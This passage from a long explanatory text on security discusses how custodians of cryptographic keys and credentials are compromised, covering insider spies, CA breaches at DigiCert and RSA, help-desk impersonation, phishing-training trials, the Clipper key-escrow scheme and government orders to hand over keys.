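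Mozilla accepted that there was no evidence of false certificates, but on 30 November it decided to stop accepting new certificates from TrustCor. It said that a CA must not have close ties, through ownership and operation, to a company that distributes malware, and that TrustCor's chief financial officer had also been an officer of the companies that owned both businesses. Two weeks later Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting TrustCor's certificates with a version due in March 2023, saying that the discussion had not shown why trust should continue. TrustCor thus had to prove that it was trustworthy, even without proof from its critics that it had misused its position.

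McPherson objected that browsers also accept CAs owned by governments and defence companies, and that they had condemned hers on conjecture. She had a point about consistency, and another participant in the discussion argued that root programs would keep making subjective decisions until they had clear rules about who may run a CA. But the absence of false certificates from the public logs is weak evidence of good conduct. Reardon said he knew of no comparable logs for the certificates TrustCor could issue for email and software, and a CA could also give an unlogged website certificate to an interception company. Browser makers cannot expect to see such abuse, so they have to consider who owns the CA.

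### Who turns, and why

Walker's arrest led the US Defense Department to set up a research centre on employees who betray its trust. One of the centre's studies, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 Americans who committed offences related to espionage up to 2015. Among the 67 who began after 1989, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60% of the recruits, or about a quarter of the 67, and family or friends recruited the rest. In most of these cases, as in Walker's, the adversary had to be easy to contact and willing to risk dealing with a stranger, but did not have to find and persuade a custodian.

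Money was a motive for 28% of the recent group, compared with 41% of those who began before 1980 and 45% of those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came second, at 22%, followed by resentment and the wish to please someone. About 68% were not paid. Some of these people probably wanted money but had no chance to collect it, since the authorities caught a quarter of the group before they had passed anything on.

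These figures include only people whom investigators identified, so an insider as careful as Walker might never appear in them. Most of the offenders gave secrets to foreign governments, which makes the study a poor guide to thefts like Postbank's, where money is the obvious motive. It does suggest that pay alone will not keep custodians loyal, and that managers should take employees' grievances and personal crises seriously.

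The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person who handles a key has a one in 10,000 chance of turning each year. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one turns within 18 years is 1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 83%. With 100 people, it is about 16%. After Walker's arrest, the Navy cut the number of people with access to secrets and introduced random briefcase checks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*.

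### Which defences would have worked

Four common defences are vetting people, requiring a second person's approval, keeping logs and replacing keys often. How well each works depends on how the adversary got inside.

| Defence | Employee who turns | Planted person | New owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Weak, because people change after they are hired | Strong, if it confirms who the applicant is | Possible, if the CA has to disclose its owners |
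| Second approval | Strong, because the insider needs an accomplice | Strong, until the attacker controls two people | None, because the owner can appoint both |
| Logging | Good against misuse in place, poor against copying | The same | Only if outsiders keep the logs |
| Replacing keys | Good against a single theft, poor against continuing access | The same | None |

Walker had passed a psychological evaluation and received a top secret clearance years before he began spying. When it came up for renewal, he forged the papers. Repeated checks on his finances might have caught him, because his wife had wondered why the family's money troubles suddenly ended. Vetting is more useful against planted workers, whose identities are false from the first day. The FBI advises employers to verify identities more strictly and to control where company laptops go. Even a volunteer project could have looked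 up the people pressuring Collin and found no trace of them.

A second approval would have made the biggest difference in several of these cases. Walker could take papers from the headquarters and photograph them in his own room. If every use of the key lists had required two people, he would have had to approach a colleague at the start, and that colleague might have reported him. XZ Utils had two maintainers, but either could publish a release alone. If Collin had rebuilt each package from the public source code and compared the results, he might have spotted the extra script.

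Logs record what people do with a key inside a system, but copying often happens outside it. Schneier (2009), in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, reproduces the abstract of a thesis by Laura Heath, who found that the Navy's audits could not, even in theory, detect illicit copying. A photographed key list is still in the safe when the auditor counts it. An HSM keeps most insiders from copying a key, so they can misuse it only inside the device, where a log can record each request. Someone still has to compare the log with the genuine requests. When a company's owner is the adversary, only records outside the company's control are reliable, such as the CT receipts that exposed WoSign's backdating.

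Postbank's key was almost impossible to replace, so one sheet of paper was enough for nine months of fraud. The Navy changed its settings regularly, so each list opened only a limited set of messages and Walker had to keep delivering new ones. This did not stop him, but each delivery risked discovery. The FBI arrested him after he left 127 classified documents at a drop site.

The three routes also have different limits. An adversary who wants to bribe an insider has to find someone willing, and anyone approached may go to the police. Buying a CA takes capital and leaves a trail in company registers. Planting someone requires neither a traitor nor much money, so it is limited mainly by labour and patience. Whoever controlled Jia Tan did more than two years of real maintenance work, and ran other personas in support, to get into a single project. AI agents that could keep up such personas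 would loosen those limits by letting one attacker wait for years inside many projects at once.

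## Deceiving support staff and administrators

A loyal, well-vetted employee can still let an attacker in by believing a lie. Support agents and administrators are obvious targets because their job includes restoring access for people who have lost it. They are custodians even if they never see a key. Besides resetting accounts, they can reissue a login device, which gives its new holder all the old holder's access, or release an activation code, which may let a stranger collect a certificate meant for a customer.

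An account is only about as secure as the easiest way into it. Suppose an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of defeating a company's login system and a one in 20 chance of talking its help desk into a reset. The chance that at least one method works is 1 − 0.999 × 0.95, or 5.1%. Making the login system perfect would lower that only to 5%.

### DigiCert's support chat

DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, sells certificates for signing software as well as for websites. Criminals want the software-signing kind because Windows is more likely to flag unsigned programs. For the most expensive grade, extended validation (EV), the CA must thoroughly check the applicant's legal identity. Industry rules also require customers to keep the private key on certified hardware, according to DigiCert's *Order a Code Signing certificate*. DigiCert can ship a suitable hardware token. According to its *Order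 code signing certificate*, the customer then types an initialization code into an installation program, which puts the certificate on the token.

In April 2026 an attacker collected some of these certificates before the customers did. DigiCert described the attack in an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker (bug 2033170), and *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) paraphrases that report step by step.

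On 2 April someone posing as a customer contacted DigiCert's support team by chat and sent a ZIP file supposedly containing a screenshot. It held a Windows screensaver file, which runs as a program when opened. Security software blocked four delivery attempts, but the fifth infected a support analyst's computer. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*, the security software on that computer had a weaker setting than company policy required, so the program could run before the blocking began. DigiCert's security team found the infection on 3 April, contained it and concluded that the attack was over.

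The next day the same trick infected a second analyst's computer, which raised no alarm because it did not have the security software. The first investigation had not checked whether every analyst exposed to the file had the software, and the second infection went unnoticed until 14 April.

The analysts used an internal portal that let them view a customer's account as the customer saw it. They could not place orders or change accounts this way, but they could see the initialization codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved and the customer had not yet collected. A code and an approved order were enough to obtain the certificate. DigiCert had assumed that only customers would see the codes. Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* reports that the company admitted treating the codes as ordinary workflow data instead of bearer credentials,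 which work for anyone who has them.

DigiCert had already checked that the customers were real companies, and the attacker obtained certificates in their names for keys that the attacker controlled. This did not require stealing a private key or breaking into the systems that sign certificates.

On 5 April, outsiders began reporting malicious programs with DigiCert signatures. DigiCert at first handled these reports as routine complaints. According to *Introducing CylindricalCanine* (Walton, 2026), the security company Expel, which had followed this malware for years, noticed that the criminals had suddenly switched to DigiCert certificates. Some were in the names of companies that had held DigiCert certificates before. This pattern suggested that someone was intercepting renewals. Expel reported it, and DigiCert reopened its investigation on 14 April and found the second computer.

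By 17 April DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates. It linked 27 to the attacker, 11 through outsiders' reports and 16 through its own investigation. It revoked the other 33 because it could not confirm that the real customers controlled them. DigiCert said it had revoked every certificate within 24 hours of identifying it, but it did not reopen the investigation until nine days after the first outside report. It backdated each revocation to the day the certificate was issued; otherwise Windows might have continued to accept malware timestamped before the revocation.

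DigiCert's report names the malware, Zhong Stealer, but not the attackers. Expel attributes the attack to part of GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese criminal group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as best known for targeting the gambling and gaming industries. Expel inferred this from similarities in the malware and tactics, so the attribution is reasonable but less certain than the sequence of events inside DigiCert.

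The company made several changes:

- It hid the initialization codes from analysts using the customer view, both in the portal and in the interface that other programs use.
- It restricted the types of file that people can send through support chat or attach to support cases.
- It required more than one login factor for administrative work and improved its logs, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack*.
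- It stopped accepting Okta FastPass, a login system tied to the employee's device, for the support portal, as reported in VPN Central's *DigiCert breach exposed EV code signing certificates*.
- It planned to grant powerful access only for as long as someone needs it, and to look for anomalies in how it issues certificates, according to CyberInsider.

Hiding the codes matters most, because it protects customers even if an attacker infects another analyst's computer. DigiCert also acknowledged that it had been lucky and that the thefts might have continued without the outside report, according to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*.

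In early May, possibly as a result of the breach, Microsoft's antivirus software mistook genuine DigiCert root certificates for malware and removed them from some Windows computers. Microsoft said the error was related to the breach, according to SANS, a security training organisation, but DigiCert's *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026) calls the two events separate.

### RSA's copies of its customers' secrets

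The DigiCert attacker got certificates one order at a time. Fifteen years earlier, intruders used an email to a few employees of the security company RSA to gain access to secrets that protected customers around the world.

RSA made SecurID tokens, small fobs that display a six-digit login code. Each token contains a secret number called a seed, and the customer's login server has a copy. Both compute

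code = F(seed, time)

where F is a scrambling function, and the code usually changes every minute. Anyone with a copy of the seed can compute the same codes without the token, though they still need to know whose token it is and often need that person's PIN. RSA kept seeds on one server, which it called the "seed warehouse", according to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*.

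In March 2011 attackers emailed two small groups of RSA employees over two days, according to CRN's *RSA SecurID Breach Blamed on Phishing Campaign*. An RSA executive later said only four people had received the messages, eWeek reported. According to Schneier's *Details of the RSA Hack*, the email appeared to come from a recruitment website and contained one line of text, asking the recipient to open the attached file. It went to the junk folder, but one employee retrieved it and opened the attached spreadsheet. The file exploited a flaw in Adobe Flash that Adobe did not yet know about, so updating the software would not have helped.

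RSA called the attack "extremely sophisticated" in its first letter to customers, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2011/VULN241* (2011) reproduces. F-Secure, which examined the email, thought it very simple. Both descriptions are fair, since a crude email delivered advanced software. The attackers then had to get from an office computer to the seeds. An RSA analyst later told WIRED that one server on the internet-connected network was linked to the seed warehouse, through a firewall that blocked all other connections. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Story of the 2011 RSA Hack* (2021) quotes the WIRED passage and calls the warehouse a single point of failure.

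RSA said at the time only that the attackers had taken information related to SecurID. According to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011), RSA confirmed in June that someone had used that information in an attempted attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin, and it offered some customers new tokens. The public account of the seeds and of Chinese responsibility came mainly from later reporting. An attacker can use a stolen seed until the customer replaces the token, whereas each DigiCert code gave the attacker one certificate that DigiCert could revoke.

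### Impersonating an employee

The people who attacked DigiCert and RSA needed a victim to run malicious software. A caller can get a login reset just by persuading the help desk, and the conversation leaves less evidence for investigators to publish.

The best-known example is the attack on the casino company MGM Resorts in September 2023. MGM told investors that the disruption would reduce its earnings by about $100 million, but it did not publicly explain how the intruders got in. The popular story of a ten-minute call to the help desk came from a social media post by a group of malware researchers, who attributed it to the criminals. SecureW2 (2026), which sells login products, presents the impersonation as fact in a brochure.

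There is better, though indirect, evidence of a deceptive call to MGM's help desk. Less than two weeks before the attack became public, the login company Okta warned that callers were persuading its customers' help desks to reset the second login factor of powerful administrators. Okta's security chief later told Reuters that MGM was among five customers attacked since August. Another of the five, the casino company Caesars, told regulators that its intruders had deceived an outside IT support company. Such a call to MGM is therefore likely, but its details remain hearsay.

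Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that intruders had entered on 17 April through a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party, and that they had known the details of the person they impersonated. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and estimated the lost profit at about £300 million. Press reports identified the third party as Tata Consultancy Services, which ran the retailer's help desk, and said that its staff had reset a password for the impostor. Tata said that the attack had not compromised its own systems or users. This does not rule out the reported reset, because a help desk agent can reset a client's password without anyone breaking into the agent's own company.

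In July 2025 the bleach maker Clorox sued its help-desk contractor, Cognizant, for $380 million over an intrusion in August 2023. The complaint quotes recordings in which an agent gives a caller a new password without checking who is calling. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, not to manage cybersecurity, and that it had performed those services reasonably. The transcripts are more direct evidence of what is said on such calls than anything public about MGM, though Clorox chose the excerpts.

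### Making a convincing lie insufficient

Passwords and six-digit codes have a common weakness, which is that a deceived employee can give them to someone else. Hardware-bound login avoids this. The employee's device holds a private key that never leaves it. When the employee logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the address of the site that the browser has actually reached:

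s = Sign(private key, challenge, address)

On a fake website, the signature includes the fake address, so the real site rejects it. The employee has no code to read out over the phone. The login server stores only the public key, so the manufacturer has no store of seeds that an attacker could steal.

In 2022, attackers sent employees of Cloudflare and the communications company Twilio text messages that led to fake login pages. Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because the company required hardware keys. At Twilio, the messages gave attackers access to customers' data. The two companies differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence for hardware keys than a trial would be.

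FastPass did not prevent the thefts at DigiCert, although Okta (2024) states that it can meet the highest US government standard for login security when running on certified hardware. FastPass confirmed that the request came from the analyst's own computer, which the attacker was operating. Requiring a fresh physical touch for each sensitive action might have slowed the thefts, but it would not have made them impossible, since an analyst who opens customer accounts all day might approve one more.

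Okta's *FastPass* reports that security researchers have turned their attention to device enrollment and account recovery, where the company finds phishing resistance harder to guarantee. An employee who has lost a hardware key has to prove their identity to the help desk in some other way.

Agents often ask for a date of birth or employee number, but a determined caller can find these out. *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info* (Greig, 2026) describes another breach, which DigiCert reported in November 2026 and which involved no known deception. An intruder used a business system that the company had accidentally exposed to the internet to reach a database containing customers' phone numbers and documents such as passports and driving licences. Anyone holding such files could pass a test that relied on them. Recognising a caller's voice is no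 safer, because software can now clone voices.

With a call-back, the help-desk agent hangs up and dials the number in the company's records. This stops a caller who only knows a lot about the employee, but not one who has also hijacked the phone number or changed the record. For powerful accounts, the company can also require a second person, such as the employee's manager, to approve the reset. The attacker then has to deceive two people, but this adds little protection if the manager only sees a message saying that the help desk has verified the caller. After the attack on Marks & Spencer, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to review how their help desks check identities, especially before resetting powerful accounts.

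Limiting what support tools can show or do is more reliable than depending on staff to spot a lie. Nobody can trick an analyst into revealing a code that the portal hides. The same limits work against bribed agents. However, they can also leave legitimate owners without help. After its change of registrar, eth.limo's owners will have no help desk to call if they lose their credentials.

### Controlled trials of staff training

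Most large companies also train employees to recognise phishing. Many send imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Researchers can test whether the lesson works by randomly choosing who gets it and comparing how often each group clicks later.

In *School of Phish*, Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues (2009) tested anti-phishing training on 515 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University. People who had received the training were less likely to give information to an imitation phishing site 28 days later, and a second lesson helped further. The training did not make them less likely to click on links in genuine messages.

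Larger workplace trials have been disappointing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees sent to a voluntary training page after failing a test became more likely to fall for later emails. The researchers suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company was protecting them. Warnings on suspicious emails did help. So did a button for reporting them, because some employees reported new campaigns quickly enough for the company to act.

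Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran the most directly relevant trial, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They randomly assigned about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health to several kinds of training or none, and sent them ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of the untrained employees. The bait made far more difference. About 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page.

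A 1.7-point reduction would make little difference to an attack like the one on RSA, which used four emails. If each recipient independently had a 10% chance of opening the file, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Lowering each person's chance to 8.3% would reduce that 34% to 29%. With 40 recipients, the figure would fall only from 98.5% to 96.9%.

These trials measured how staff, most of whom had many other duties, responded to emails. They do not show whether rehearsed calls would help a small team of help-desk agents who handle resets every day and can follow a fixed procedure instead of judging each message. Training such a team could be worthwhile even if general phishing lessons are not.

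### Careless users or careless design

In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse objected to security departments' habit of treating employees as careless. They analysed 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviewed 30 people in two organisations. Many employees broke the rules, for example by writing passwords down, but often because they had to remember several frequently changing passwords or because the rules conflicted with how they worked. Security staff had also told them little about the actual threats. On this view, blaming users leaves the faulty system in place for the next person.

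The DigiCert case fits this argument well. Parkinsond blamed the support employee in *DigiCert*, on the MalwareTips forum. Hackread wrote that the employee kept trying after the first four attempts were blocked, but CyberInsider wrote that the attacker repeatedly sent the file, and DigiCert mentions only delivery attempts. Either way, opening customers' files was part of the analyst's job. The company let strangers send programs through the chat, left one analyst's computer unprotected and displayed codes that were as good as certificates. It should also have cut off the sender after four blocked attacks in a row.

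At RSA the employee bears somewhat more responsibility, because the mail system had put the message in the junk folder. Still, genuine messages end up there too, and employees have to look for them. F-Secure asked why Excel supported embedded Flash. Opening one spreadsheet also should not have given an attacker a route to the seeds, and RSA's managers, not the recipient, decided how to store them.

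Clorox's allegations are harder to reconcile with Adams and Sasse's view. The company says that it gave Cognizant a clear procedure for verifying callers and that agents ignored it. If so, poor supervision or negligence may explain the failure better than an unworkable rule. Even so, the reset system accepted an agent's decision without proof that the check had taken place. If it had required the employee's manager to confirm the request before issuing a new password, the agent could not have skipped the procedure.

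## Key escrow and legal orders to hand over keys

Clorox's complaint describes an agent who gave a password to someone with no right to it. An investigator with a court order does have a right to the data, at least under local law, and a judge can fine or jail a custodian who refuses to hand it over. What investigators get depends on what the custodian holds. Governments have tried several times to ensure that somebody always holds a copy of the key or a means to recover it, which is called key escrow. Many companies do this voluntarily, because customers who forget a password want their files back.

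### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced a device for encrypting ordinary telephone calls. US officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency hurriedly designed an encryption chip, called Clipper, that would let police decrypt the calls. According to Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), AT&T recalled its original model and put Clipper in the replacement, and the government agreed to buy many of the new devices. The government announced the chip in April 1993. Export law then treated strong encryption as a munition, but manufacturers would be free to sell Clipper abroad.

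Each chip left the factory with its own 80-bit secret, the unit key. The government split its copy into two numbers, A and B. NIST, the federal standards institute, would hold one and a branch of the Treasury the other, and together they gave

unit key = A ⊕ B

The symbol ⊕ means to compare two binary numbers digit by digit and write 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If A starts 1011 and B starts 0110, the unit key starts 1101. A or B alone revealed nothing about the unit key, as with a single share in Shamir's scheme.

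For each call, the two devices agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key. The sending chip then produced a Law Enforcement Access Field:

serial number (32 bits) + session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) + checksum (16 bits) = 128 bits

The sending chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" built into every compatible chip. The field included a checksum, a short number computed partly from the session key. To stop people from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field with a valid checksum.

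Police with a warrant would record the call and the field, decrypt the field with the family key to get the device's serial number, and give that number to both agencies. The agencies' key components, A and B, would together produce the unit key, which decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call. The unit key never changed, so it would also work on any other call the police had recorded from that device. Only rules and the police's own equipment could stop them from decrypting calls made outside the dates on the warrant.

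### Guessing the checksum

The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could test only the checksum and could not tell whether the field contained the session key. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed how a sender could exploit this. Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and the NSA had lent him a prototype card that used the same escrow system.

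If the sender makes up a random 128-bit string, the chip decrypts it into random-looking digits, and the last 16 match the right checksum once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. The sender's own card would test each string, which took about 38 milliseconds. The average search therefore took

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds

or about 42 minutes. Luck made a large difference. Half of all searches would finish within 29 minutes, but 37% would still be running after 42. With 60 cards working at once, the average fell to about 42 seconds. The recipient's unmodified device would accept the forged field, and investigators who decrypted it would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key.

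With a single card, the delay was too long for live telephone calls but tolerable for email and stored files. The method removed the government's access without weakening the encryption, so nobody could use it to read other people's messages. Blaze suggested a longer checksum, but the 128-bit field had no room for one. By the same arithmetic, a 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search to about five years on one card, but only a month on 60. Even a perfect checksum would not have stopped two cooperating users, who could generate fields for themselves and never send them.

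NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic design objective and that the private sector could choose whether to use it. The second point was a weak defence, because criminals could also choose not to use it. Officials could still reasonably hope to catch people who used whatever encryption came with their equipment, but only if Clipper became standard, which it never did. Blaze thinks it would have failed even with a sound checksum. The phones cost over $1,000 each when software could encrypt for almost nothing, and a growing database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. By the end of the decade, the government had relaxed its export rules and given up on escrow.

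### The argument over lawful access

The British government argued for access to encrypted data in November 2026, in a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). A spokesperson said that a judge can authorise the police to enter a criminal's home, open a parcel or search a car, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson also said that privacy matters but should not come at the expense of public safety, and that elected governments and independent judges should strike the balance, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". The European Commission says that 85% of criminal investigations now rely on electronic evidence, as quoted by CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team. On this view, the judge is the safeguard, and a system that no warrant can open puts some evidence beyond the reach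 of any court.

The best-known reply was *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze. They argued that mandatory access would reverse good practice, because forward secrecy depends on deleting keys and escrow requires somebody to keep them. It would also add complexity to an internet with millions of apps, and probably introduce flaws that nobody foresaw and few could detect. Whoever held the keys would become a target worth almost any effort to attack. They also asked how such a system would work across borders. A company that decrypts messages for one government will find it hard to refuse others, including those without independent judges.

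Two cases support the third argument. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the lawful interception functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment to tap the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. In both cases the attackers exploited access that the companies had built or kept for the police, though neither case involved escrowed encryption keys.

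Supporters of access answer that companies already guard keys of comparable power, such as those that sign updates for a billion phones. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a scheme along these lines. Each phone would store its own unlocking code, encrypted with the manufacturer's public key. Police would need a warrant and the phone itself, and unlocking the phone would permanently disable it, so nobody could use the method secretly or on millions of people at once. This is a better answer than Clipper was. It doesn't threaten forward secrecy, because the phone has to keep a key to its stored files anyway.

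However, a company signs updates fairly rarely and on its own schedule. An unlocking service would handle requests from thousands of police forces, and a hardware security module cannot tell a genuine warrant from a forged one, so every request would depend on staff whom an attacker could deceive or bribe. The objections of Abelson and colleagues are therefore strongest against access to messages in transit. They are weaker, but still serious, against access to phones the police have already seized.

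It is harder to establish how much investigators lose without escrow. Blaze points out that US police met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could usually find the readable data, or the key, on a computer at either end. The figures predate WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which only the people in a conversation can undo and which WhatsApp finished introducing in 2016. They also exclude cases in which police did not request a wiretap because they expected to hear nothing useful.

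### Escrow as a default setting

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, turns on automatically on many home computers. It has a recovery key for owners who get locked out. Microsoft encourages owners to store this key in their Microsoft account, where the company can read it. In early 2025 the FBI served a warrant on Microsoft in an investigation of alleged fraud against Guam's pandemic unemployment programme. Microsoft handed over the recovery keys for three laptops, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*.

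Thomas Brewster of Forbes first reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had given the FBI BitLocker encryption keys, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026). CyberInsider's *Microsoft quietly gave FBI access to BitLocker encryption keys* calls this the first publicly known handover of its kind and reports that the defendant pleaded not guilty. Microsoft says it receives about 20 such requests a year and often cannot help because the owner never uploaded the key.

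Twenty requests a year is hardly mass surveillance, and a recovery key is useless without the laptop, but the arrangement resembles Clipper with fewer safeguards. One company holds the whole key, whereas Clipper would have split it between two agencies, and many owners probably don't know that a copy exists. Key escrow spread this way through a convenient default, without a law, after the US government had failed to spread it with export rules and large orders for telephones.

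Under the standard settings for iCloud, Apple keeps the keys to a customer's data in its data centres, so it can restore the data for a customer who loses a phone and can decrypt it under a warrant. iMessages travel with end-to-end encryption, but the standard backup includes a key to them. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection (ADP), keeps the keys to backups, photos, notes and most other data only on the customer's devices. Apple still holds the keys for mail, contacts and calendars, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Before turning ADP on, customers must set up a recovery key or name a contact who can help them if they lose access, because Apple will no longer be able to.

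### Lavabit's key

In June 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, to let the FBI collect data about one customer's connections. The customer was Edward Snowden, who had just leaked secret NSA documents. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, resisted, the government demanded the private keys that protected every customer's connections.

Lavabit had about 400,000 accounts. It encrypted many customers' stored mail under their passwords, but it received those passwords at each login. Anyone with the connection keys could intercept the logins and decrypt any earlier traffic they had recorded that lacked forward secrecy. Prosecutors said they would look only at the one account. Levison offered to collect that customer's data himself, but they refused, partly because he would not supply it in real time.

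Levison first handed over the keys as eleven pages of tiny print, which the government called largely illegible. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He complied after two days and shut the service down on 8 August. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 without deciding whether the government could demand such keys, because Levison had not raised his main objections in time.

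The CA that had issued Lavabit's certificate revoked it once the handover became public. CAs must revoke a certificate when an outsider obtains its private key, even if that outsider is the FBI. Levison's main difficulty was that one key protected every customer, so he could not obey an order about one of them without exposing the rest.

### The British order to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to change its service so that investigators can use their powers. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that Apple received one in January 2025. The notice covered iCloud users worldwide, including those with Advanced Data Protection (ADP), and required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable" and provide data under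 a warrant. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February, and Apple withdrew ADP from the UK the same month.

Apple appealed to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The government wanted to keep the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. American officials objected to an order that reached American customers. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order in September, apparently limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's case days later because of a "change in circumstances".

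Apple began a second case in July 2026. On 19 November the judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ruled on the government's refusal to confirm that it had given Apple a notice, and confirmed that it had. They inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind earlier press reports, so confirmation would tell hostile states and criminals little new. They accepted that publishing the notice's full contents would damage national security. They have not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

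Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

As of 21 November, new British customers could not turn on ADP. Existing users will have to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but Apple had set no deadline. The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has had for years. That is fair for standard iCloud accounts, but Apple has never been able to decrypt most ADP data. Martin judges that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. That seems right for new British customers, because their keys now go to Apple's data centres, where a warrant can reach them. The withdrawal gave the government no new access to the data of customers abroad or, so far, of Britons who keep ADP.

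### Ordering a change to the software

Microsoft could hand over a BitLocker key because it had a copy. A company that designs its service so that it never holds the key can only be ordered to change the design. Changing the design is slower and more noticeable than copying a key from a database, and it usually cannot recover data the company has already made inaccessible to itself. Such an order can still be very effective, because most devices install any update their manufacturer signs.

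The FBI tried this in 2016 with the work iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The county government, which had employed the attacker and owned the phone, agreed to the search. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed growing delays between attempts. A judge ordered Apple to write and sign a special version of the phone's software without these limits, so that the FBI could try every passcode. Apple had designed its phones so that the calculation behind each attempt takes about 80 milliseconds. Without the other limits, the longest possible searches would be:

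- four digits: 10,000 × 0.08 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- six digits: 1,000,000 × 0.08 seconds, or about 22 hours
- ten random lowercase letters and digits: 36¹⁰ × 0.08 seconds, or about nine million years

Apple refused, arguing that other investigators would soon ask for the same thing. The FBI dropped the case in March after paying someone else to get into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was legal.

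A long passcode protects a phone that stays locked in an evidence room, but if the owner is still using the phone, an update could copy the key, the passcode or the messages on the screen once the owner unlocks it. The Canadian email service Hushmail had advertised that not even its own staff could read encrypted mail, but in 2007 it emerged that the company had given American investigators readable messages from three accounts. Customers of its simpler webmail typed their passphrases into Hushmail's server, and a court order could make the company keep those passphrases.

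In 2018 two senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could secretly add an investigator to a suspect's group chat. The encryption would work normally, but the investigator would also hold a key. The company would have to stop the app from announcing the new member, so every user would rely on software designed to mislead some of them. The officials wrote that details of any such scheme would probably become public.

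Users would be better protected if phones accepted only updates recorded in a public log, much as browsers accept only logged certificates. A company could not then secretly send one suspect a special version, and researchers could examine the version that everyone received. Logs would not stop a government from openly imposing a change on everyone. The withdrawal of ADP, for example, took effect even though it was public from the first day.

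EU lawmakers are arguing over client-side scanning, in which an app on the user's device checks messages or pictures for child sexual abuse material before encrypting them, so nobody needs the key. In July 2026, EU countries extended until 2028 a temporary regime that lets messaging services scan voluntarily and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The EU is still negotiating a permanent law. The European Parliament wants to limit detection to suspects identified by a judicial authority, while the member states agreed in November 2025 on voluntary scanning.

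The presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, has since revived proposals to scan private messages, to be discussed in early December 2026. By 1 December, 594 scientists and researchers had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which opposes the proposals. The signatories argue that the technology is too unreliable and would expose millions of innocent people's private data, and that scanning messages on the device would undermine encryption without breaking it.

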